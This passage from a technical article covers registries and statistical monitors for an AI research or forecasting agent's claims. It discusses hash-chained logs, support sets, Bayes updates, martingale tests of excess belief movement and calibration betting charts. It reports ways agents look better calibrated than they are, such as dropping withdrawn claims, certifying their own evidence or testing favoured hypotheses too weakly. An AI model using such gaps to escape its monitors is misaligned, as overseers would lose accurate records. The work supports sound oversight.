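| Predicted observation | About 80 wrong predictions in 400 orders, against about 40 if nothing has changed |
| Resolution rule | True if at least 60 of the first 400 orders from 8 June are wrong, otherwise false; void if tracking data are missing for more than 20 |
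| Deadline | 31 July |
| Evidence | None yet |
| Dependencies | C-012: the error rate on these orders was 10% before the update |
| Status | Proposed |
| Revisions | None yet |

The statement omits any claim that the update caused the rise, because an error count couldn't establish the cause. The limit of 60 lies between the two expected counts, and under either error rate the count would fall on the wrong side of the limit by chance less than 1% of the time. The entry records the model version because a new version needs its own baseline.

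Leaving out a claim's scope can make a true claim false. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives an example from research on image classifiers. A paper claims that, on four named datasets, a measure called LCA distance predicts accuracy on unfamiliar images better than ordinary accuracy does. The reported correlations support this on all four. On a fifth dataset, ordinary accuracy is the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.58 for LCA distance, but the claim explicitly excludes that dataset. A checker who tested every row of the table would wrongly reject the claim, and one who ignored the list of datasets couldn't tell whether the fifth result counted against it.

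### One claim from proposal to resolution

The log of C-031 might then run as follows. The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, worked through below.

| Date | Event | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | The agent proposes the claim | 0.35 | Proposed |
| 7 June | The agent attaches evidence E-88: 3 of 30 orders wrong | 0.15 | Under test |
| 12 June | An engineer finds that the old model predicted 12 of the 30 orders, all correctly; E-93, with 3 of 18 wrong, replaces E-88 | 0.42 | Under test |
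| 15 July | 78 of the 400 orders are wrong | 0.42 | Resolved true |

The company had rolled out the update gradually, so 12 of the orders in the first sample were outside the claim's scope. The engineer marked E-88 as superseded, gave the reason, and added E-93 as a new record rather than correcting E-88.

If she had overwritten E-88, the log would show an agent that moved from 0.35 to 0.42 and turned out to be roughly right. It would omit the five days the agent spent at 0.15 because it hadn't checked which model made the predictions. A monitor should detect that mistake if it keeps happening, but overwriting would leave no sequence of revisions to monitor.

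A registry can make later tampering visible by chaining its entries with *hashes*, short fingerprints that a program computes from a text and that change if the text changes. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) built such a log for research agents. In their tests, it detected all 250 deliberate corruptions and raised no false alarms on 25 intact histories. They point out that someone with full write access could still recompute the whole chain. The company could guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the team.

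### Withdrawn, ambiguous and overdue claims

A registry that drops withdrawn claims can make an agent look better calibrated than it was, even if every entry is recorded accurately. Suppose an agent records 100 claims at 80% confidence, of which only 65 are true. As evidence comes in, it withdraws 20 of the 35 false ones. Of the 80 claims that remain, 65 are true, or 81%, so the agent looks almost perfectly calibrated.

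The company can fix this by resolving withdrawn claims under their original rules whenever someone can still observe the outcome. The agent may stop working on a claim and say why, but its earlier probabilities still count. If nobody can establish the outcomes of the 20 withdrawn claims, the company can only report that between 65 and 85 of the 100 claims are true, which is consistent with both good calibration and considerable overconfidence.

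A registry needs a similar rule for voiding ambiguous claims. C-031, for example, becomes void if too much tracking data is missing, and the agent agreed to that condition before it knew the result. Anyone who decides to void a claim afterwards should not have seen the agent's probability, and the registry should keep the entry and record the reason. A large share of void claims suggests that the agent writes vague claims.

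Open claims can also distort the record. "Carrier B will lose a shipment by 31 December" can resolve as true on any day, but as false only on 31 December, so every such claim resolved before then is true. The company should therefore compare claims by deadline and list any still unresolved after their deadline as overdue.

In *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?*, Takagi had five instances of a language model estimate whether claims from an autonomous research agent would hold up. Only 17 of the 35 claims had a usable answer. For claims that were still open, Takagi used the agent's own confidence, counting at least 0.7 as verified and below 0.5 as unverified, and left out those in between. Takagi acknowledges that this rule is circular. An overconfident agent would confirm its own claims, and the model instances would score well by agreeing with it.

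### Three ways to revise a probability

The simplest rule is to ask the agent for a new probability whenever it records new evidence. This rule works for any kind of evidence, including a paper or a derivation, but it doesn't ensure that the size of the revision matches the strength of the evidence.

Bayes' rule does force this if somebody can say how probable the evidence is under each alternative. It multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

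new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

For C-031 the alternatives are error rates of 20% and 10%, so each error again multiplies the odds by 2 and each correct prediction multiplies them by 8/9. Three errors in 30 orders give a likelihood ratio of 2³ × (8/9)²⁷, or 0.33, which lowers the probability from 0.35 (odds of 0.54) to 0.15 (odds of 0.18). With the 12 irrelevant orders removed, the likelihood ratio is 2³ × (8/9)¹⁵, or 1.37, which raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.42.

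The result depends on the choice of the two alternatives and on the assumption that each piece of evidence is new. If the agent attached the same 30 orders twice, once as a table and once as a chart, the probability would fall to 0.06. A registry can prevent this by linking evidence to the underlying orders and rejecting duplicates.

Even when the agent states its own probabilities, an auditor can use Bayes' rule to check them. A revision from 0.35 to 0.16 implies that the evidence was about 2.8 times as probable if the claim was false as if it was true. The auditor can then ask whether that kind of experiment could plausibly produce such strong evidence.

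The third rule comes from safety engineering. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide the assessment of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, they are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

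One example is a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and almost no uncertainty. During operation, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the system misses at least half the cones in a frame.

The update first uses *cumulative fusion* to combine the new observations with the old ones, much as adding up the counts would. If the system violates the limit in three of ten frames, this step lowers the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. A penalty then moves part of the belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. If the share moved equals the disbelief for those ten frames, which is 3/12, the belief drops to 0.72.

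Herd and colleagues chose this departure from Bayes' rule deliberately, because a violation should prompt action at once, while its absence is only weak evidence of safety. As a result, the belief no longer estimates a frequency. In this example, the system would need more than 11,000 frames without a violation to return to 0.95. Recovery is easier in the paper's demonstration, because Herd and colleagues add uncertainty to the test result at the start. The rule suits a standing claim such as "the detector is safe to use", where the main danger is a false sense of security, but it is a poor choice for forecasts that are later tested for calibration.

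### When supporting evidence is withdrawn

Withdrawing E-88 affected only one claim, but in a larger registry a withdrawn result may support dozens, some of which support decisions or sentences in a report. With Bayes' rule, the registry can recalculate the probability without the withdrawn result's likelihood ratio. With the penalty rule, it has to replay the log from the start, which is possible only if the log is complete. If the agent stated the probability itself, the registry cannot recalculate it. The agent has to state a new one, and nobody can be sure that the withdrawn result no longer influences it.

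The registry first has to find the affected claims, and simple links between claims and evidence aren't enough. Suppose the company's agent claims that carrier B is faster than carrier A. One argument compares arrival times (E1) and depends on a check that both carriers handled similar parcels (E2). A separate randomised trial (E3) would be sufficient by itself. If the registry lists E1, E2 and E3 as three independent supports, it will still treat the claim as supported after losing E2 and E3, even though E1 is worthless without E2.

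AutoResearch's ledger therefore groups evidence into *support sets*, here {E1, E2} and {E3}. The claim needs at least one set in which all the evidence is still valid. It also depends on *required premises*, such as accurate tracking data, and on things that are not evidence but could invalidate it, such as the script that calculates arrival times. If any of these fails, the claim is in doubt, even if both support sets are intact.

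The ledger derives the claim's state from these links. A claim is *unsupported* if it has never had enough accepted evidence, *supported* if it has, and *verified* if all the evidence in its best support set has also passed technical checks. It becomes *contested* when valid evidence also contradicts it, and *stale* when it has lost something it needed. A stale claim blocks the export of any manuscript that relies on it. Replacement evidence doesn't inherit the old links, so someone has to decide whether it supports the claim.

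All this depends on complete and correct links. Kumar and colleagues tested the ledger on artificial research records in which they knew every true dependency. With perfect links, it found every affected claim. When they deleted 5% of the links, 17% of the manuscript statements that should have been blocked remained usable. When they kept every link but treated each joint requirement as a set of independent supports, 57% remained usable. Spurious links gave invalid claims an apparent second argument. With 30% spurious links, 61% of the invalid statements remained usable.

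They also replayed 13 real corrections to scientific software, from projects such as scikit-learn. Each time, the claim lost its support when the corrected result replaced the old one and regained it after somebody attached the new result. But the developers had drawn these links themselves, and it is still unknown how often a research agent would register the right ones.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

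*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) gives the most complete account of an agent running its own registry. Its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol assigns every hypothesis an identifier, a probability, a predicted observation and a hash-chained event log. The registry never deletes an event and computes the current state by replaying the log.

The agent uses the registry through seven tools. One proposes a hypothesis, one attaches evidence and records the new probability, and one changes the hypothesis's state. Two create new hypotheses by refining or merging old ones, and two read the registry. A hypothesis starts as *proposed*, moves to *under test*, and ends as *supported*, *refuted*, or, if the agent can't test it further, *dormant*.

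The agent chooses its own probabilities, but the software enforces two rules. The first, an evidence gate, lets the result of a computation or analysis change a hypothesis's probability only if the agent certifies that the method was adequate and the result valid. The registry keeps uncertified results but does not change the probability. The second rule lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of at least 0.8, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below.

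Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions about a *machine-learned interatomic potential*, a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The agent had to find out which crystal structure the potential predicts to have the lowest energy, and explain the pattern, for each of three families of compounds: dioxides, double perovskites (oxides containing two different metals in similar positions), and compounds of a metal with one other element. The agent used GPT-5.5. It proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses per task and brought all of them to a final state. It ended each task with a general rule, and gave the three rules probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90.

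The logs record how the agent's confidence in its claims changed. For the double perovskites, it proposed with a confidence of 0.45 that differences in size and bonding between the two metals could order them even without a difference in charge. After two tests, it raised its confidence to 0.83. Its confidence in a textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in a refined version of that explanation fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

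For comparison, an agent that plans, acts and replans worked toward the same goal with the same model and computational tools. Each agent ran three times. Of the planning agent's steps, 83% were tests and none were belief updates. The agent with the registry followed a piece of evidence with a belief update 78% of the time.

This comparison shows that agents use a tool for recording belief updates when they have one, but it did not test whether the registry led to more accurate conclusions. The registry agent had such a tool and a prompt about handling hypotheses, and every use of the tool that changed a probability counted as an update. The planning agent had neither, so its updates could appear only in free text, which a language model classified.

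The protocol also requires much more of the agent. With the weaker GPT-5.4 mini, the agent left an average of 36% of its hypotheses open. In one of three runs with GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

More worryingly, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it didn't test those hypotheses severely enough. The thresholds make the second explanation more likely. The next table shows how strong the evidence must be for either verdict, calculated with Bayes' rule from the average starting probability for each way of creating a hypothesis.

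| Origin of the hypothesis | Average starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed for "supported" | Likelihood ratio against it needed for "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.35 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Inspired by another hypothesis | 0.56 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Refined from another hypothesis | 0.70 | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Merged from several | 0.81 | None | 17 |

An average merged hypothesis starts above the threshold for support, before the agent has tested it. Some of that confidence may be justified, since its parents have already been tested. But a hypothesis that combines all its parents' claims can't be more probable than the least probable parent. Four independent hypotheses at 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.66. A stricter registry would require new evidence for every merged hypothesis, whatever its starting probability.

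A threshold on the agent's probability is also a weak substitute for a resolution rule. On 7 June, the agent's probability for C-031 was 0.15, low enough that the protocol would have let the agent close the claim as refuted, but it resolved as true five weeks later.

### Who decides the verdict

In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent runs the test, certifies the evidence and states the probability that permits the verdict. In other designs, the agent doesn't make all of these decisions itself.

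*Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) leaves updates to the language model but adds a separate review step. Its agent explores a dataset without a set question. For each main hypothesis, it also records alternatives, possible artefacts and robustness checks. It writes down the expected effect before each analysis. The review marks each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive. Any "red flag", such as a sample size that doesn't match the code's output, caps confidence at 0.6.

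Another experiment tested whether keeping records between rounds makes a difference. On 40 datasets, a separate language model judged how well the evidence supported each final claim and how much the claim added to a first look at the data. Of the full system's 261 claims, 64 scored well on both. Without the lasting records, the same procedure produced 184 claims, of which 24 scored well on both, and the average score for evidential support fell from 3.8 to 3.1 out of 5. This is better evidence for keeping a registry than the comparison with the planning agent, because it concerns the quality of the claims. But a plain agent with none of these components scored 4.2 for support, although its claims were mostly simpler and only 47 of 381 scored well on both.

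*ADMET-EvO* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds models to predict how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. A language model proposes a change to the data, the features or the model, and ordinary code alone tests it and decides the result. The code marks the change as supported if the average improvement exceeds 0.005, as rejected if performance falls by more than 0.005, and as inconclusive in between. The system keeps failed and inconclusive experiments in the denominator when it reports its results.

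Each reported value is also graded as certified, independently confirmed, development-only, exploratory, or waiting for an external result. Before the final test, the system fixes the complete recipe with a hash, which amounts to a small preregistration. In a separate experiment on the sources of improvement, most verdicts held up on new data. Sixteen of the 17 feature changes that had repeatedly helped in validation still gave an improvement of at least 0.005, and 11 of 13 model changes still helped.

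ARATest, a system by He and colleagues, attaches an executable check to each claim. An ordinary entry in their format already contains the statement, its conditions, what would disprove it, its status, the supporting experiments and the related claims. ARATest adds two fields that specify the type of comparison and exactly which numbers to compare. Fixed code then returns *holds*, *violated* or *inconclusive*, and saves the numbers behind every violation so others can repeat the check. Passing never raises a claim's status, because a pass covers only the cases checked.

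The checks are reliable for the few claims they cover. Of 243 claims in 33 research records, 54 received a faithful check with all the necessary evidence. Running the code settled 40 of those claims, and 32 held. When He and colleagues planted 553 errors in tables, ARATest found them all, while two versions of a language-model judge found 342 and 319.

| Design | Possible verdicts or states | What decides |
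|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | Supported, refuted, dormant | The agent, within limits of 0.8 and 0.2 |
| StatefulDiscovery | Supported, weakened, refuted, inconclusive | A review by the language model, with confidence capped after a red flag |
| AutoResearch | Unsupported, supported, verified, contested, stale | Fixed code, from links that somebody has declared |
| ADMET-EvO | Supported, rejected, inconclusive, failed | Fixed code, from measured improvement |
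| ARATest | Holds, violated, inconclusive | Fixed code, from a comparison that somebody has declared |

The delivery company can easily run a rule like the one in C-031 in code, so the agent doesn't need to be involved in resolving the claim. Explanations such as those in the materials tasks can't be resolved by a simple count, so somebody has to judge them.

### A sound record of an unsound result

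AutoResearch's label "verified" means that the files are present and unchanged, the program ran successfully, and the recorded result follows from the files. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave the question of whether the experiment is valid evidence for the claim outside the ledger. The first sample for C-031 would have passed all three checks: the file was intact, the query had run, and the file contained three errors in 30 orders. But the sample was not valid evidence for the claim, because 12 of the orders came from the old model.

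The materials rules have the same limitation. The agent checked each rule by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined, but it tested those predictions against the same interatomic potential. Takahara and Mizoguchi say that the rules' agreement with real crystals remains to be examined. A probability of 0.97 in the log is therefore the agent's own estimate about the potential.

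A failed check can also mislead. Of the eight violations ARATest found, two exposed errors in published papers, where the text contradicted the paper's own table. The papers' authors confirmed both errors. Four other violations arose when software converted the papers into research records. In one such record, the software had swapped two column headings, and the published claim was correct.

Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing the agent's certification with automatic checks where possible, or having an independent agent review the evidence. For audits of this kind, the registry entry has to link to the individual orders and record which model version predicted each one. If E-88 had contained only the summary "3 of 30 wrong", the engineer could not have found the 12 orders that didn't belong.

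## Telling a justified revision from a fault in a forecaster

In the log of C-031, the agent's probability fell from 0.35 to 0.15 and later rose to 0.42. A chart that raised an alarm at any revision of more than 0.15 would have flagged both changes, although both followed Bayes' rule. The agent's mistake was to count 12 orders that the old model had predicted, and the size of a revision doesn't distinguish that mistake from its correction.

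A forecaster's probabilities usually jump because of new evidence, and a forecaster whose probabilities never jumped would be ignoring that evidence. But the world may also have changed, so that claims that used to warrant a probability of 80% now warrant 60%. The agent then works as before, but its probabilities are wrong until it learns of the change. Or the way the agent forms beliefs may have changed, for example because a new version of the model shifts its probabilities twice as far in response to every sample. The company wants an alarm only in the last two cases, and it also wants to know whether to update the agent's knowledge or repair the agent.

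### A test that needs no outcomes

Suppose the agent gives a claim 0.6 today and expects to give it 0.7 tomorrow. Whatever reason it has to expect the rise is already a reason to say 0.7. A coherent forecaster therefore can't predict the direction of its own next revision, and its next probability equals its present one on average:

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything known at *t*] = *p*ₜ.

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*, and it can still jump. When the probability of C-031 was 0.35, the agent's beliefs implied a 13.5% chance that its prediction for the next order would be wrong. A wrong prediction would have raised the probability of C-031 to 0.519, and a correct one would have lowered it to 0.324. The weighted average, 0.135 × 0.519 + 0.865 × 0.324, is still 0.35.

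Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test. They define the *movement* of a revision as its square, (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)², and the *uncertainty* of a probability as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Multiplying out the terms gives

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2*p*ₜ − 1)(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁).

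The first factor on the right is fixed before the agent revises, and the second averages zero, so their product averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever evidence arrives. If monitoring continues until the claim resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, and the expected total movement is *p*₀(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the starting probability.

Take a claim whose probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 before it resolves as true:

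| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The movement of 0.51 is about twice the 0.25 that a coherent forecaster would show on average, but a coherent forecaster can exceed that average because evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, starting from 0.5, a coherent forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07, and they estimate numerically that the true limit is near 1.31. Even in one simple simulated process, where the limit was about 0.65, a movement of 0.51 would not be flagged.

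Too little movement on a single path is even weaker evidence of a fault. The probability that a carrier will get through the year without losing a shipment can rise from 0.5 to 1 in tiny daily steps and be correct every day, even though the squared changes add up to almost nothing.

Averaging over many claims reduces the effect of luck. For 200 independent claims that start at 0.5 and resolve, Augenblick and Rabin's bound puts a coherent forecaster's total movement between 14.6 and 85.4 with at least 95% probability. An average movement of 0.51 per claim would give a total of 102, which is outside this range. Their main test, which is less conservative, averages the excess over all revisions, divides by the standard error, and compares the result with a normal distribution. It also works on claims that are still open, because each revision by a coherent forecaster has an expected excess of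 zero. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the test only once the total movement reaches 3.

More than three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and by this test their beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. Excess movement therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait of a forecaster, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor it for change.

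The test misses some faults. The excess is always zero for a revision that starts at exactly 0.5, so an agent that raised every such claim to 0.75 without reason would pass at that step. An agent that ignores some of its evidence also passes, because its beliefs are those of a coherent forecaster who never saw that evidence.

A forecaster can fail this test without reasoning badly. It expects zero excess under its own probabilities, but the actual average is zero only if those probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose an agent assigns 80% to each of a set of claims, never revises before they resolve, and 60% of them come true. The average movement at resolution is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.28, which exceeds the initial uncertainty of 0.16. Either a change in the world or a fault in the agent could produce this excess.

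### What the test has found in language models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A separate language model estimates the tested model's confidence at each reasoning step. The paper then fits a line that predicts each revision from the belief before it. For a coherent forecaster, the slope is zero. A positive slope means *entrenchment*, where high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

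When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, so at each step a belief of 0.9 gained about 0.03 relative to a belief of 0.1. On contested opinions it averaged 0.103. Steeper slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts across the forecasting set-ups, but there was no such link for paper decisions. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old.

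Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite tendency in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of chemistry and protein experiments and received real results after each batch. All five over-reacted, with positive excess movement and a negative slope at every step. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

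The two findings may be compatible. He, Shirado and colleagues studied reasoning without a search for new evidence, while Akke and colleagues studied the response to new data. A research agent could grow too confident in a hypothesis between experiments and then over-react when a result arrives. The two errors would partly cancel in a combined average, so a company should chart revisions made with new evidence separately from those made without it. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, errors that could also cancel out in an average.

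*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests revisions made without new evidence. Its test conditions only on the question and the model's own earlier answers, and requires that the model's belief not shift systematically as those answers accumulate.

Measurement noise can make a sound forecaster look over-reactive. If a forecast of 0.6 is misread as 0.7, the chart shows a rise that didn't happen, then a fall when the next reading is accurate. With a noise variance of σ², each reading adds 2σ² to the expected excess. The noise also biases the fitted slope downward. To check this, Akke and colleagues simulated an agent that reasons perfectly and added noise to the measurements of its beliefs. The usual slope was −0.035, which wrongly suggested over-reaction.

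To correct the slope, they used the belief from one step earlier, whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the present revision. This brought the simulated agent's slope to 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. To correct movement, they estimated the noise from how successive revisions tend to reverse each other, then subtracted it. Real over-reaction that the agent soon takes back also produces reversals, so this correction may remove some of the fault along with the noise. The excess movement that remained in the five models is therefore more convincing. Noise can't easily explain the entrenchment that He, Shirado and colleagues found, because noise pushes the slope in the opposite direction.

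A registry stores the agent's own numbers, so it needs no second model to read them, but the agent may still give different numbers when asked twice. If the standard deviation of this noise is 5 percentage points, a claim with ten recorded probabilities gains 10 × 2 × 0.05², or 0.05, in expected excess. For a claim that starts at 0.5, that is 20% of the expected movement, as large as the excess among the human forecasters. The company can measure the noise by asking the agent several times with the same evidence. Whether to subtract it depends on the purpose because, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, large random swings in beliefs that somebody really holds are themselves a departure from rationality.

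### Betting on outcomes

Once claims resolve, the company can test calibration directly. Let *y* be 1 if a claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. If claims with a stated probability *p* come true that often, *y* − *p* averages zero, and a gambler who bets on it can't expect to gain. Each resolved claim multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 + λ(*y* − *p*).

The company has to choose λ before the outcome is known. The choice of λ may depend on *p* and on earlier outcomes, and λ has to lie between −1/(1 − *p*) and 1/*p* so that the capital can't become negative. A negative λ is a bet that fewer claims will come true than the agent says. If the company suspects that claims stated at *p* come true with frequency *q*, the best choice is λ = (*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

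Suppose claims stated at 80% begin to come true only 60% of the time. Then λ is −0.2/0.16, or −1.25. A false claim doubles the capital and a true one multiplies it by 0.75. To detect a change, the company restarts the capital as in a CUSUM, or adds up fresh stakes as Shin and colleagues do. After the change, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.105 per claim.

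With γ = 1,000, the first-order delay is 6.9/0.105, or about 66 resolved claims, which takes 13 weeks at five claims a week. At that pace, 1,000 claims take nearly four years, so this setting allows about one false alarm in that time. A company that accepted one false alarm a year would set γ at 260 and wait about 53 claims, or ten to eleven weeks. Smaller faults take too long to detect in a registry of this size. If the 80% claims came true 75% of the time, detection with γ = 1,000 would take about 940 claims, or three and a half years, even with the best λ.

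The same λ doesn't suit every claim. At *p* = 0.1, a λ of −1.25 would turn the capital negative as soon as a claim came true. The sign of λ may also have to change. An overconfident agent's 80% claims come true 60% of the time, and its 20% claims come true 40% of the time. With equal numbers of both, *y* − *p* averages zero, so a running total of *y* − *p* misses the fault. Betting −1.25 on the 80% claims and +1.25 on the 20% claims detects it.

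*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops this kind of test for forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as one for tomorrow's temperature. The test uses where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcome falls below the 10th percentile a tenth of the time, below the median half the time, and so on. The paper gives the example of a weather forecaster whose forecasts are too warm for half a year and too cold for the other half. A test at the end of the year may find nothing because the two errors cancel, while a running test can catch the first error as it happens.

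*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applies such tests to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Calibration failed in distinct episodes. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series from their joint history, produced overconfident forecasts for the United States during the financial crisis and for the euro area when inflation surged after the pandemic. Simple benchmarks mostly stayed calibrated. After an alarm in such a period, the operator should look for a change in the economy before looking for a bug.

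The shape of the chart helps show when the forecasts were miscalibrated. According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a rising curve marks a period of miscalibration. A falling curve means that the forecasts are either calibrated or now miscalibrated in a different way, which the bets were not designed to detect.

### Slow, shared and repeated outcomes

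The 13-week figure is calculated as if claims resolved immediately and independently. Claim C-031 took six weeks to resolve. If that is typical, the alarm comes about 19 weeks after the agent changes.

The order in which claims resolve can cause a false alarm. Suppose the agent gives 80% to each of 100 claims that something will happen by the end of the quarter, and exactly 80 are true. The true ones resolve during the quarter and keep the CUSUM at or near zero. The 20 false ones resolve on the last day, and the tenth of them takes the chart past 6.9, although the agent is perfectly calibrated. As with late labels, the company can avoid this by waiting until the deadline has passed and then entering the claims in the order the agent stated them.

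Several claims may depend on one event. Suppose a storm falsifies ten claims stated at 80%, and each bet doubles the capital. Multiplying the ten factors gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so one storm is enough to raise the alarm. The company should instead average the factors, which gives 2, and multiply the capital by that. The average of several fair bets is still a fair bet, however closely the outcomes are linked.

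Overlap in time is harder to handle. Suppose the agent states every week whether carrier B will meet its target four weeks from now. When it makes a forecast, the previous three are still unresolved, and one strike could decide all four. In the worst case, four forecasts at 80% always come out the same way. The product of the bets is then 16 with probability 0.2 and 0.32 with probability 0.8, which averages 3.45 instead of 1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

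Grob and colleagues describe a remedy from Arnold and colleagues, which splits the forecasts into four sequences, each containing every fourth week. Within a sequence, each outcome is known before the next forecast, so the company can safely multiply the bets together. It then averages the four sequences' highest values so far. Because these peaks can come at different times, it has to raise the threshold by a factor of *e* × ln *h*, where *e* is 2.718 and *h* is the number of sequences. With four sequences and a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm, the threshold rises from 20 to about 75. If all four sequences grow at the same rate, detecting the fall from 80% to 60% takes about 165 weekly forecasts, compared with 29 if each outcome were known before the next forecast.

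Henzi and Ziegel's 2022 remedy adjusts each bet so that the ordinary product is valid again, though Grob and colleagues warn that it can be very conservative. Both remedies cap the total risk of a false alarm and don't restart after a long sound period. For a chart that does restart, the company could run four CUSUMs, each with threshold ln γ. The chance of any false alarm within *t* forecasts is then at most *t*/γ, by the bound on early false alarms given earlier. But each chart gets only one outcome every four weeks, so it needs about five years to collect 66 outcomes. Five unrelated claims a week would give a monitor far more evidence than a weekly forecast of the same thing.

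Repeated forecasts of a single event need different treatment because they share one outcome. Scoring all three of C-031's probabilities would count its outcome three times. One solution is to score only the probability that stood at a fixed time, such as a week after the agent proposed the claim, but this discards the rest of the history.

The martingale property offers a way to use all of it, because the outcome is just the last revision. A bet on each revision is fair given everything before it, and so is the product of the bets. To bet on excess movement, the company multiplies the capital by

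1 + *c*(2*p*ₜ − 1)(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁),

where any *c* from 0 to 8 keeps the factor from becoming negative. With *c* = 2, the path from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 1 gives factors of 1, 1.48, 1.20 and 0.84, a product of 1.49. One such path is almost no evidence, but 18 in a row would pass 1,000. Claims that move on the same piece of evidence again have to share one averaged bet.

Finally, the mix of questions can change. Suppose that among claims stated at 80%, those about carriers come true 90% of the time and those about software 70%. If there are equal numbers of each, the agent looks calibrated. If the company starts asking only about software, the share of claims that come true falls to 70% and the chart drifts toward an alarm, although the agent has not changed. Separate charts for the two subjects would have shown both errors from the start, but each would have gathered evidence half as fast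 because it received only half the claims.

### Choosing among the charts

Many registries report the *Brier score*, the squared gap (*y* − *p*)² averaged over resolved claims, where lower is better. It measures accuracy as well as calibration, so it also rises when questions get harder. A calibrated agent scores 0.16 on claims that it gives 80%. If the world becomes less predictable, so that only 60% of these claims come true, and the agent lowers its forecasts to 60%, its score rises to 0.24. If it keeps saying 80%, its score rises to 0.28. Two thirds of the rise from 0.16 to 0.28 comes from harder questions and one third from miscalibration.

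Calibration has the opposite weakness, because an agent can stay calibrated while its predictions become less informative. An agent that gives half its claims 90% and the other half 50%, and is calibrated at both levels, has a Brier score of 0.17. If it stops using the evidence and gives every claim 70%, it is still calibrated and bets at its stated probabilities are still fair, but its Brier score worsens to 0.21.

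A more direct score is the gap between the agent's actual revision and the one that the evidence implies. For C-031, three errors in 30 orders imply a change of −1.1 in the log-odds, which lowers the probability from 0.35 to 0.15. If the agent had gone to 0.05 instead, its change would have been −2.3, about twice the implied one. Suppose a sound agent's gap averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new model version doubles every response to evidence of this strength. A CUSUM would then detect the change after about three revisions at γ = 1,000, while a calibration chart would need dozens of resolved claims. But the score works only if somebody has stated the likelihoods in advance, which is feasible for counts of errors and much harder for a literature review.

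| Chart | What it needs | Harder questions, stated honestly | World changes without the agent's knowledge | Agent over-reacts | Agent ignores evidence and states the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess movement | History of revisions | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Calibration bets | Outcomes | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Brier score | Outcomes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
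| Actual minus implied revision | Likelihoods stated beforehand | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

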